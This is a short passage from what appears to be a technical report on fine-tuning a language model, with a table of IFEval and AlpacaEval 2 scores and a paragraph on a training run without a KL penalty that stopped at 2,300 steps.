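| IFEval (explicit instructions) | 83.9 | 80.6 | 89.0 | 93.8 |
| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, adjusted for length) | 69.1 | 78.6 | 74.2 | 69.1 |

The team reports that leaving out the KL penalty caused neither instability nor overoptimisation. But the model's chat score fell back to its level before DPO. The team stopped at 2,300 steps because of limited computing power, before performance had levelled off.
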